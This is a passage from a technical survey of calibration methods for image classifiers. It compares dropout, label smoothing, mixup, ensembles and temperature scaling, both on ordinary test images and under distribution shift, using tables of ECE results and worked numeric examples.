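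*Navigating Noise* (Ferianc, Bohdal and colleagues, 2023), a larger version of the study, used wider ResNets and retuned everything. This time, dropout raised ECE from 4.0% to 4.5% on CIFAR-10, left it almost unchanged on CIFAR-100 (5.8% to 5.5%) and lowered it from 16.4% to 10.3% on Tiny-ImageNet.

Simple changes to the images reduced ECE more. Random cropping and flipping lowered it to 1.9% on CIFAR-10, 4.8% on CIFAR-100 and 6.5% on Tiny-ImageNet. AugMix, which blends several altered copies of one image and keeps its label, lowered it to 1.2%, 4.4% and 4.9% on the same datasets. The networks without noise were trained without cropping or flipping, which most training recipes for these datasets include, so some of dropout's benefit may disappear in a network that already uses them.

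Ferianc and colleagues did not apply temperature scaling in either study, so we cannot tell from their results whether dropout improves calibration after temperature scaling. Scaling would not remove the gain in accuracy.

Stochastic depth is similar to dropout but skips whole layers at random. Guo and colleagues trained 110-layer ResNets with and without it.

| Dataset | Training | Raw ECE | After temperature scaling |
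|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 4.60% | 0.83% |
| CIFAR-10 | Stochastic depth | 4.12% | 0.60% |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| CIFAR-100 | Stochastic depth | 12.67% | 0.96% |

Most of the 3.9-point drop in raw ECE with stochastic depth on CIFAR-100 came from higher accuracy. The error rate fell by 2.9 points, so if both networks were overconfident throughout, average confidence fell by only about one point. After temperature scaling, the remaining ECE differences of 0.2 to 0.3 points are too small to separate from noise on 10,000 test images. The much lower NLL on CIFAR-100 after scaling is better evidence that stochastic depth kept an advantage.

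### Default strengths

People often use these methods at a default strength taken from earlier papers. Pearce (2021), in *Adaptive confidence calibration*, a master's thesis at McGill University, tested three common defaults: label smoothing with α = 0.05, mixup with a = 0.2, and a dropout rate of 0.2 in the last layer only. Pearce also trained versions that adjusted the strength after every epoch:

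new strength = old strength + 0.5 × (overconfident part of ECE − underconfident part)

If the overconfident part is 0.04 and the underconfident part is 0.01 on held-out images, the strength rises by 0.015. The table gives the raw ECEs.

| Training | CIFAR-10, VGG11 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100, VGG11 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.92% | 4.02% | 19.07% | 15.17% |
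| Label smoothing, default | 4.10% | 3.96% | 3.27% | 5.61% |
| Label smoothing, adjusted | 4.65% | 2.83% | 1.96% | 2.15% |
| Mixup, default | 7.31% | 5.24% | 3.46% | 3.03% |
| Mixup, adjusted | 2.03% | 2.50% | 1.95% | 1.51% |
| Last-layer dropout, default | 6.70% | 4.54% | 19.43% | 15.02% |
| Last-layer dropout, adjusted | 2.38% | 2.89% | 6.15% | 6.98% |

Default mixup worked well on CIFAR-100, but on CIFAR-10 it made the networks underconfident and gave a higher ECE than ordinary training. The adjusted mixup strength ended near 0.10 on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 on CIFAR-100, with little difference between the two architectures. For label smoothing, the adjusted strength ended between 0.027 and 0.053, so the default of 0.05 was at the high end.

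Default last-layer dropout left the networks about as overconfident as before. With 512 inputs to the last layer, a dropout rate of 0.2 keeps about 410 active, and losing the rest would seldom change the predicted class, so dropout hardly limits the logits. When the rate was adjusted during training, it rose to between 0.96 and 0.99, which would leave about 5 to 20 inputs active. Pearce found that training was too slow if the rate started that high.

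Pearce also fitted a temperature, but only to ordinary networks. Their ECEs on CIFAR-100 were then 11.7% for VGG11 and 5.7% for ResNet-50, compared with 2.0% and 1.5% for the adjusted mixup networks. This comparison is probably unfair to temperature scaling, because all of the remaining error was in one direction and a different temperature would have removed much of it. Guo and colleagues used temperature scaling on other overconfident networks and reached 1% to 2% on CIFAR-100.

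### Monte Carlo dropout

In 2016, Gal and Ghahramani proposed keeping dropout on at test time, a method called Monte Carlo dropout. The network processes each image many times, dropping a different random set of units in each pass, and the prediction is the average of the resulting probabilities. Gal and Ghahramani interpreted this as an approximation to Bayesian averaging, which combines the predictions of many plausible networks.

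Monte Carlo dropout averages the probabilities from many random passes, which gives lower confidence than the usual single pass with all units active. If dropout acts only on the last layer, the single pass produces the average of the logits over all random passes. Suppose the logit for "cat" exceeds the logit for "dog" by 1 in half of the random passes and by 5 in the other half. The single pass has a margin of 3 and a confidence of 0.95. Monte Carlo dropout averages confidences of 0.73 and 0.99, which gives 0.86. The curve from logits to probabilities flattens near 1, so the low-margin passes lower the average by more than the high-margin passes raise it. Confidence falls further when the passes predict different classes.

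Averaging the passes helps less when their probabilities are similar, and if they are nearly the same, the average stays just as overconfident as a single pass. If a single pass is already calibrated, averaging makes the network underconfident.

Wen and colleagues tested Monte Carlo dropout with 20 passes through a 28-layer Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They describe it as one of several efficient ensemble methods that earlier work had found to improve calibration considerably. Adding mixup to dropout made ECE worse on both datasets, though they show dropout's ECE only in graphs.

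### Ensembles

A deep ensemble consists of several networks with the same architecture, each trained from different random starting weights. Suppose one network gives "cat" a probability of 0.95 and another gives it 0.35, with the rest going to "dog". The first predicts "cat" with 0.95 confidence and the second predicts "dog" with 0.65, so their average confidence is 0.80. The ensemble averages the probabilities for each class and predicts "cat" with a confidence of 0.65. An ensemble's confidence equals the average of its networks' confidences when they all predict the same class, and is lower when they don't.

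Ensembling usually raises accuracy as well, which narrows the gap from the other side. Suppose two networks classify 100 images into two classes.

| Images | Number | Each network's confidence | Each network's accuracy | Ensemble's confidence | Ensemble's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks agree | 80 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Networks disagree | 20 | 0.80 or 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
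| All | 100 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.84 |

On each of the 20 images where the two networks disagree, one has a confidence of 0.80 and the other 0.60, and each network is the more confident one on half of these images. The ensemble predicts the more confident network's class, which is right on 12 of the 20. Each network is overconfident by 8 points and the ensemble by 4. If the individual networks had been calibrated on average, the same 4-point shift would have left the ensemble underconfident by 4 points.

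This may explain why Albzour and Lam's ensemble, which averaged two temperature-scaled networks, had a higher ECE than the better of the two alone. It is safer to average first and then fit one temperature to the ensemble's probabilities.

An ensemble's advantage in NLL over its average member is certain to survive if the members themselves are rescaled first. The logarithm curves downwards, so

−log(average probability of the true class) ≤ average of −log(probability of the true class)

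If the image with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.35 shows a cat, the two networks' losses are 0.05 and 1.05, which average 0.55, while the ensemble's loss is 0.43. The ensemble's loss is never higher than the networks' average loss, whatever their probabilities, and this includes temperature-scaled networks. There is no such guarantee for ECE. There is also none for Monte Carlo dropout compared with a single pass using all units, because that pass is not one of the passes it averages.

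Wen and colleagues' ensembles of four Wide ResNets, trained without mixup, had ECEs of 0.78% on CIFAR-10 and 2.1% on CIFAR-100. Guo and colleagues' single Wide ResNet-32 had similar ECEs after temperature scaling, 0.54% and 2.32%. The ensembles were much more accurate, at 97% against 93% on CIFAR-10 and 83% against 72% on CIFAR-100, partly because their networks were larger. Someone who wants only a low ECE can get it with far less computation by fitting a temperature.

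Ensembles may also separate correct predictions from incorrect ones better than single models, but the gain is not always large. Hofman and colleagues tested selective classification on ImageNet and found that a single ResNet-50 was highly competitive, though several methods beat it. They concluded that how a method builds its ensemble matters more than how it represents uncertainty.

### Ensembles of mixup networks

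Mixup and ensembling both lower confidence, so together they can lower it too far. Wen and colleagues measured this for deep ensembles and for BatchEnsemble, which needs less memory because its four members share most of their weights. Each member multiplies the shared weights by its own small set of factors. The table gives the ECEs for Wide ResNets.

| Dataset | Ensemble | No mixup | Mixup | Mixup on selected classes |
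|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Deep ensemble | 0.78% | 6.15% | 1.92% |
| CIFAR-10 | BatchEnsemble | 1.8% | 6.4% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Deep ensemble | 2.1% | 9.42% | 5.22% |
| CIFAR-100 | BatchEnsemble | 2.8% | 9.7% | 2.3% |

Mixup raised accuracy in all four cases, by 0.5 to 1.3 points, but made the ECE three to eight times as large. On CIFAR-100, the reliability diagrams showed that a single mixup network was underconfident and a BatchEnsemble of mixup networks was more so. Two estimators that reduce the bias of ECE gave the same ranking of methods on CIFAR-10. Label smoothing also harmed the ensembles, especially at strengths of 0.2 and above.

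Part of the problem is that the mixup was strong. Wen and colleagues used a = 1, a setting at which Thulasidasan and colleagues had already found ECEs of 9% to 10% in single networks. Milder mixup might overshoot less. On ImageNet, adding mixup to BatchEnsemble only raised the ECE from 2.0% to 2.1%.

The last column of the table shows their remedy. After each epoch, they compare confidence and accuracy for every class on held-out images, and in the next epoch they apply mixup only to the classes on which the network is overconfident. On CIFAR-10, they applied mixup to cats and dogs in more than 80% of the epochs, and to cars and ships in fewer than 10%. This kept nearly all of the gain in accuracy. It also gave BatchEnsemble a lower ECE than training without mixup, but deep ensembles were still worse calibrated than those trained without mixup.

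AugMix does not change the labels, so Wen and colleagues expected it to combine well with ensembles. It lowered the deep ensemble's ECE to 0.59% on CIFAR-10 but raised it to 5.13% on CIFAR-100, so avoiding softened labels does not always prevent the combination from worsening calibration.

Rahaman and Thiery proposed temperature scaling for underconfident mixup ensembles in 2020. Temperature scaling keeps the accuracy gained from mixup. Wen and colleagues found that it also lowered the test ECE of ensembles trained with their selective mixup.

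## Calibration when the test images differ from the training images

Researchers usually measure calibration on test images from the same source as the training images. The images a network sees in use often differ, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner, fog covers a road, or a wildlife camera moves to another forest. This distribution shift usually makes the network more overconfident, because its accuracy falls by more than its confidence. A regulariser that leaves a network underconfident on unshifted images can therefore give it a low ECE on shifted ones. Temperature scaling fitted on unshifted images can remove that advantage.

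### The 2019 benchmark

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran an early large comparison of calibration methods under shift. They trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, then tested each on 80 distorted copies of its test set, made by applying 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five severities. They fitted the temperature on undistorted images. The table gives the quartiles of ECE across the distorted test sets.

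| Dataset | Method | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary network | 5.7% | 12.7% | 28.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Temperature scaling | 2.2% | 4.9% | 18.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Monte Carlo dropout | 2.1% | 3.4% | 17.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ensemble of ten | 3.1% | 3.7% | 11.0% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary network | 5.7% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| ImageNet | Temperature scaling | 3.1% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
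| ImageNet | Monte Carlo dropout | 1.7% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| ImageNet | Ensemble of ten | 2.2% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

Temperature scaling helped, but it left large calibration errors on the more harmful distortions. Ensembles did best there, although on CIFAR-10 their lower-quartile error was slightly higher than that of temperature scaling. Ensembles probably did better because the predictions of separately trained networks differ more on distorted images, which lowers the ensemble's confidence as its accuracy falls. Temperature scaling cannot adapt like this because it applies the same temperature to every image.

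Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in single networks and found no improvement under moderate or severe distortion, so the ensemble's advantage did not come from its total size. Five networks were enough to get most of the benefit of ensembling.

The evidence for dropout is weaker than its ECE suggests. On ImageNet, dropout raised the median Brier score from 0.733 to 0.754, so its probabilities were worse overall. The ensemble lowered the score to 0.667, but temperature scaling lowered it only to 0.726.

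### Why accuracy falls faster than confidence

Fog or blur removes details that a network needs to tell classes apart. The network still computes logits from what is left, using weights it learned on clear images. During training, a confident mistake on a clear image raises the loss, and the weight update reduces that confidence. If the training set has no foggy images, training never corrects confident mistakes on them, so confidence on foggy images may fall less than accuracy does.

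Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured how clouds affect calibration on satellite and aerial photographs. They took 16 encoders (networks that turn an image into features) and kept their weights fixed. For each of four classification datasets, they trained a new last layer on clear images and then added artificial clouds to the test images. Average accuracy fell from 84% on clear images to 34% at severity 3 and 15% at severity 5. Almost every network became overconfident, and at severity 5 their ECEs ranged from 32% to 82%.

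Encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images became more overconfident on cloudy images than those pretrained on ordinary photographs. On two datasets where all encoders received the same colour channels, average ECE rose from 2.3% on clear images to 44% at cloud severity 3 for encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images, and from 2.4% to 25% for those pretrained on ordinary photographs.

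To look for an explanation, Lehmann and colleagues measured how well the arrangement of images in feature space survives corruption, using an index where 1 means no change. The index averaged about 0.82 for the satellite encoders and 0.61 for the others, yet the satellite encoders lost just as much information about the classes. If the features barely move, the last layer keeps producing large logits, even when the largest one is for the wrong class. The evidence is a correlation across 15 encoders in a single run, so it supports the explanation but does not prove it.

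A shift between training and test images does not always harm calibration. In *Expectation Consistency Loss*, Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026) study shifts that change how common each kind of image is but not the probability that a given image belongs to each class. They prove that a calibrated classifier stays calibrated after such a shift if and only if images with the same predicted probabilities have the same average true class probabilities before and after it.

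Suppose a network gives a confidence of 0.8 to many indoor and outdoor photographs. If it classifies 80% of each kind correctly, changing the mix doesn't affect its calibration on these photographs. But if it classifies 90% of the indoor ones and 70% of the outdoor ones correctly, it is calibrated on an even mix but overconfident by 10 percentage points on outdoor photographs alone.

### Underconfidence that looks like robustness

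A shift can change two networks' accuracy and confidence by the same amounts and still leave them with very different ECEs. In the example below, networks A and B are equally accurate, but B's confidence is always 10 points lower. Each network is either overconfident in every bin or underconfident in every bin, so its ECE is the difference between its average confidence and its accuracy.

| Images | Accuracy | Confidence of A | ECE of A | Confidence of B | ECE of B |
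|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Mild shift | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Moderate shift | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| Severe shift | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.07 |

From clean images to severe shift, confidence rises by 17 points relative to accuracy in both A and B. As B's accuracy drops by 25 points, its ECE falls from 0.10 to 0.01 because its confidence starts lower relative to accuracy, not because B is more robust. Fitting a temperature on clean images would raise B's confidence to about the same level as A's and remove its advantage under shift.

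In tests by Minderer and colleagues, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent was the model family that was strongly underconfident on clean ImageNet images. Its raw ECE fell as the image corruption became more severe. After they fitted temperatures on clean images, its ECE rose with severity, as it did for every other family.

Minderer and colleagues trained EfficientNet-B4 networks on ImageNet with several amounts of label smoothing and tested them on ImageNet-C, a corrupted copy of the validation images. Before temperature scaling, a smoothed network always had the lowest ECE, and the best amount of smoothing depended on the severity of the corruption. After temperature scaling on clean images, the network trained without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every severity. ResNets behaved similarly. Minderer and colleagues concluded that smoothing biases confidence much as a temperature does, but without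 fitting the size of the bias to data. They recommend training without smoothing and applying temperature scaling afterwards.

A rough calculation shows why no single amount of label smoothing suits every severity of corruption. With 1,000 classes, smoothing lowers a confidence of p to about (1 − α)p, assuming it has the same proportional effect on corrupted images as on clean ones. If mild corruption leaves an unsmoothed network with an average confidence of 0.80 and an accuracy of 0.76, an α of 0.05 would close the gap. If severe corruption leaves it with an average confidence of 0.60 and an accuracy of 0.45, α would have to be 0.25, which would make the network badly underconfident on clean images.

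### Eight tasks with real shifts

Artificial corruptions may not behave like the changes that networks encounter in practice. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), researchers at Imperial College London therefore used eight tasks with shifted images from real sources.

| Images | Classes | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Living17: animals | 17 | The subtypes within each class |
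| Entity30: varied objects and living things | 30 | The subtypes within each class |
| Wildlife cameras | 182 | Location, and how common each species is |
| DomainNet: everyday objects | 345 | From photographs to clip art, paintings and sketches |
| Chest X-rays | 2 | Scanner, patients, and how common disease is |
| Retinal photographs | 5 | Equipment, country, and how common disease is |
| Mammograms | 4 | Scanner |
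| Tissue slides | 2 | Staining protocol |

The researchers trained 420 networks. They trained 240 from scratch, one for each combination of six architectures, five losses and eight tasks. The other 180 started from foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad collections of images. The losses were cross-entropy, label smoothing with α = 0.05, the confidence penalty with β = 0.1 (which the study calls entropy regularisation), label smoothing combined with the confidence penalty, and focal loss. The smoothing and penalty strengths were the same for all tasks, since a user cannot tune them on shifted images they do not yet have. The researchers also tested ten post-hoc methods.

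For networks trained from scratch, combining label smoothing with the confidence penalty gave raw outputs with the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks and the lowest Brier score on six. On Living17 and Entity30, the combination's ECE was half that of cross-entropy. Neither regulariser alone was as consistent. Accuracy differed little between the losses.

Label smoothing and the confidence penalty together lower confidence by more than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose a network can fit a training image freely in a 17-class task. The loss is lowest when the true class has a probability of about 0.999 with the penalty alone, 0.953 with smoothing alone, and 0.912 with both. This happens because smoothing lowers the probability to a range where the penalty has a stronger effect.

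Lowering confidence often raised ECE on unshifted images. Network B in the example above is likewise worst calibrated on clean images.

After post-hoc calibration, no loss consistently beat cross-entropy, and for nearly all the post-hoc methods the researchers found no significant differences between the losses. They concluded that people who calibrate their networks after training do not need a special training loss. On unshifted CIFAR images, Wang and colleagues had likewise found no advantage for label smoothing after temperature scaling.

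### Unrelated images in the calibration set

The most effective post-hoc methods for single networks used images unrelated to the task. The researchers supplemented the held-out images with about 10% as many photographs from Textures, a public collection of surface patterns. They gave each texture photograph equal target probabilities for all classes, then fitted the temperature as usual. This lowered ECE and the Brier score under shift on all eight tasks, including the medical ones, whose images look nothing like the textures.

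The added images push the temperature up, because their uniform targets favour low confidence. Suppose there are 1,000 held-out images from two classes, the network is right on 90% of them, and it gives every image the same confidence. Temperature scaling would set that confidence to 0.90. Adding 100 texture photographs, each with a target of 0.5 for both classes, lowers it to (900 + 50) / 1,100 = 0.864. The network is then underconfident by 3.6 points on ordinary images, so its accuracy can fall somewhat before it becomes overconfident.

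The study also found a drawback, as methods fitted with texture photographs sometimes had a much higher ECE on unshifted images. The results also cast doubt on more elaborate methods. One recent method uses unrelated images and sets a separate temperature for each image from the overall level of its logits. Its inventors had reported the best results under artificial corruption, but ordinary temperature scaling did at least as well with the same unrelated images, so those images accounted for the benefit. Another method adjusts each temperature according to how far the image's features lie from those of known images. It helped considerably on mammograms, made some methods worse on tissue slides and changed little on several other tasks.

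### Foundation models and ensembles

Networks fine-tuned from foundation models were better calibrated under shift than networks trained from scratch, whichever post-hoc method the researchers used. A vision transformer pretrained as a foundation model was also better calibrated than one of the same size trained from scratch, so the gain came from pretraining, not size. Label smoothing plus the confidence penalty again had the lowest raw ECE under shift, on six of the eight tasks. Temperature scaling with texture photographs gave the lowest average of shifted and unshifted ECE on six tasks.

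In the same study, ensembles of three networks were better calibrated under shift than their members with every calibration strategy. Fitting a temperature to each member before averaging gave a lower ECE on shifted images than fitting one temperature to the averaged probabilities, though the latter gave a lower ECE on unshifted images in five of the tasks.

This is probably because an ensemble of calibrated networks tends to be underconfident on ordinary images. The underconfidence helps when accuracy falls, but fitting a temperature to the ensemble removes it. The advice to average first and rescale afterwards therefore holds only if the new images resemble the held-out ones.

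Texture photographs often made ensembles less well calibrated, even under shift. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* reports that texture photographs raised the ECE of ensembles on shifted retinal photographs, mammograms and tissue slides. The texture photographs and the ensemble's averaging both lower confidence, and together they can lower it too far, as can combining mixup with ensembling.

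### Newer networks under shift

Hekler and colleagues tested their six ImageNet networks on two sets of real photographs as well as on ImageNet-C. ImageNet-V2 has 10,000 new photographs collected by the same procedure as the originals. ImageNet-A has 7,500 photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassifies them, so it is a much harder test.

On ImageNet-V2, the raw ECE of the three newer networks (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) was 2.2 to 3.7 percentage points lower than on ordinary ImageNet, while the three older networks' raw ECE was 1.6 to 5.1 points higher. On ImageNet-C, the newer networks' ECE fell as the corruption became more severe, even though their accuracy also fell. Hekler and colleagues attribute this to the newer networks being underconfident on ordinary images, which the shift partly offsets.

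The networks whose ECE fell on ImageNet-V2 were not necessarily well calibrated. ConvNeXt's raw ECE fell from 9.4% on ordinary ImageNet but was still between 5.7% and 7.2% on ImageNet-V2. The older vision transformer's rose from 3.8% to between 5.4% and 8.9%, so the two networks had similar errors on ImageNet-V2.

Confidence also rose relative to accuracy by similar amounts in the newer and older networks. If the newer networks were underconfident in every bin on both datasets, the fall in their ECE means that their confidence rose by 2.2 to 3.7 points relative to accuracy. The corresponding rise for the older networks was 1.6 to 5.1 points, if they were overconfident in every bin. On this mild shift, most of the apparent contrast between the two groups comes from whether they were underconfident or overconfident to begin with.

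Under harsher shifts, the newer networks seem to have been more robust. Their reliability diagrams moved less towards overconfidence than those of the older networks, and after post-hoc calibration they still had lower ECEs, even under severe shift. Minderer and colleagues had found similar differences between families in 2021. The ECE of vision transformers and MLP-Mixers rose more slowly with corruption than that of other families, before and after temperature scaling. Within most families, larger networks were better calibrated under severe corruption, although they were slightly worse calibrated on clean images.

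Pretraining probably matters more than architecture here. Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned four of the architectures on photographs of skin lesions and applied 15 kinds of corruption, including dark corners and printed characters. As usual, ECE rose along with the error rate, even for ConvNeXt and BEiT. They concluded that the robustness on ImageNet came from training, especially pretraining on large numbers of similar images. ConvNeXt still had the lowest ECE and the highest accuracy on the corrupted skin images, so architecture may also have some effect.

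It is less clear whether calibration on ordinary images predicts calibration under shift. Minderer and colleagues found that the model families with the best combination of accuracy and calibration on ImageNet generally remained the best on shifted images. Lehmann and colleagues found that their encoders' ECE rankings on clear images and at cloud severity 3 were almost unrelated (rank correlation 0.07). However, the encoders' ECEs on clear images were so similar that chance may have largely determined their ranking there. Three of the four test sets have about 1,000 images, few enough that even a perfectly calibrated network would have a measured ECE of roughly 2% to 3%, and the average measured ECE was below 4%. Large differences in calibration between networks may carry over to shifted images even if small ones do not.

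### When a fitted temperature does harm

Temperature scaling improved calibration under shift in the 2019 image experiments but harmed it for some of the newer networks. The effect depends on whether the fitted temperature lowers or raises confidence. Ordinary networks from 2019 were overconfident on clean images, so the fitted temperature lowered the confidence of every prediction. This also helps under shift, but does not fully correct the overconfidence. In 2025, ResNet and the older vision transformer still benefited in this way on ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A.

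If a network is underconfident on clean images, the fitted temperature raises every confidence. This improves calibration on clean images, but it removes the underconfidence that would have offset a fall in accuracy on shifted images. Compared with no correction, temperature scaling raised EVA's ECE by 1.8 points at corruption severity 4 and by 3.4 points at severity 5. It made EVA's calibration worse even on ImageNet-V2. ConvNeXt still gained from post-hoc calibration on ImageNet-V2, but not on ImageNet-A. All the post-hoc methods that Hekler and colleagues tried, including more flexible ones, raised EVA's ECE at severities 4 and 5.

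Temperature scaling can worsen calibration even if the network is still somewhat underconfident on the shifted images. If confidence is 3 points too low and the correction raises it by 8, the network becomes overconfident by 5 points.

Separating the effect of low confidence from sensitivity to shift reconciles the three main studies. Low confidence gave some protection to the smoothed networks in Minderer and colleagues' experiment, the networks trained with smoothing and the confidence penalty at Imperial College, and the newer networks tested by Hekler and colleagues. Fitting a temperature on clean images removed that protection and exposed the networks' actual sensitivity to shift. Neither study that varied the loss found that regularisation consistently reduced this sensitivity.

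A user who expects a shift can still correct the network by choosing a temperature higher than the fitted one, which gives the same kind of protection as smoothing. The user can change the temperature later without retraining, whereas smoothing is built into the weights. Both methods require the user to guess how severe the shift will be. In the example of networks A and B, a 10-point reduction in confidence gives nearly perfect calibration under moderate shift but leaves an ECE of 0.10 on clean images.

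The same trade-off appeared when Lehmann and colleagues replaced the last layer with a Gaussian process, a less confident classifier that represents uncertainty about the function from features to classes. This roughly halved ECE on images with severe cloud but tripled it on clear images.

A user who has labelled images from the new source can fit a new temperature to them. Dong and colleagues propose a training loss that needs no labels from the new source. They group images from both sources by predicted probabilities, estimate each source's average true class probabilities within each group, and penalise differences between the sources. The estimates come from an extra classification layer, which uses the same features as the original classifier and is trained on the old source's labels. If the shift has made those features unreliable, the estimates may be wrong in the same way as the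 confidences they are meant to correct.
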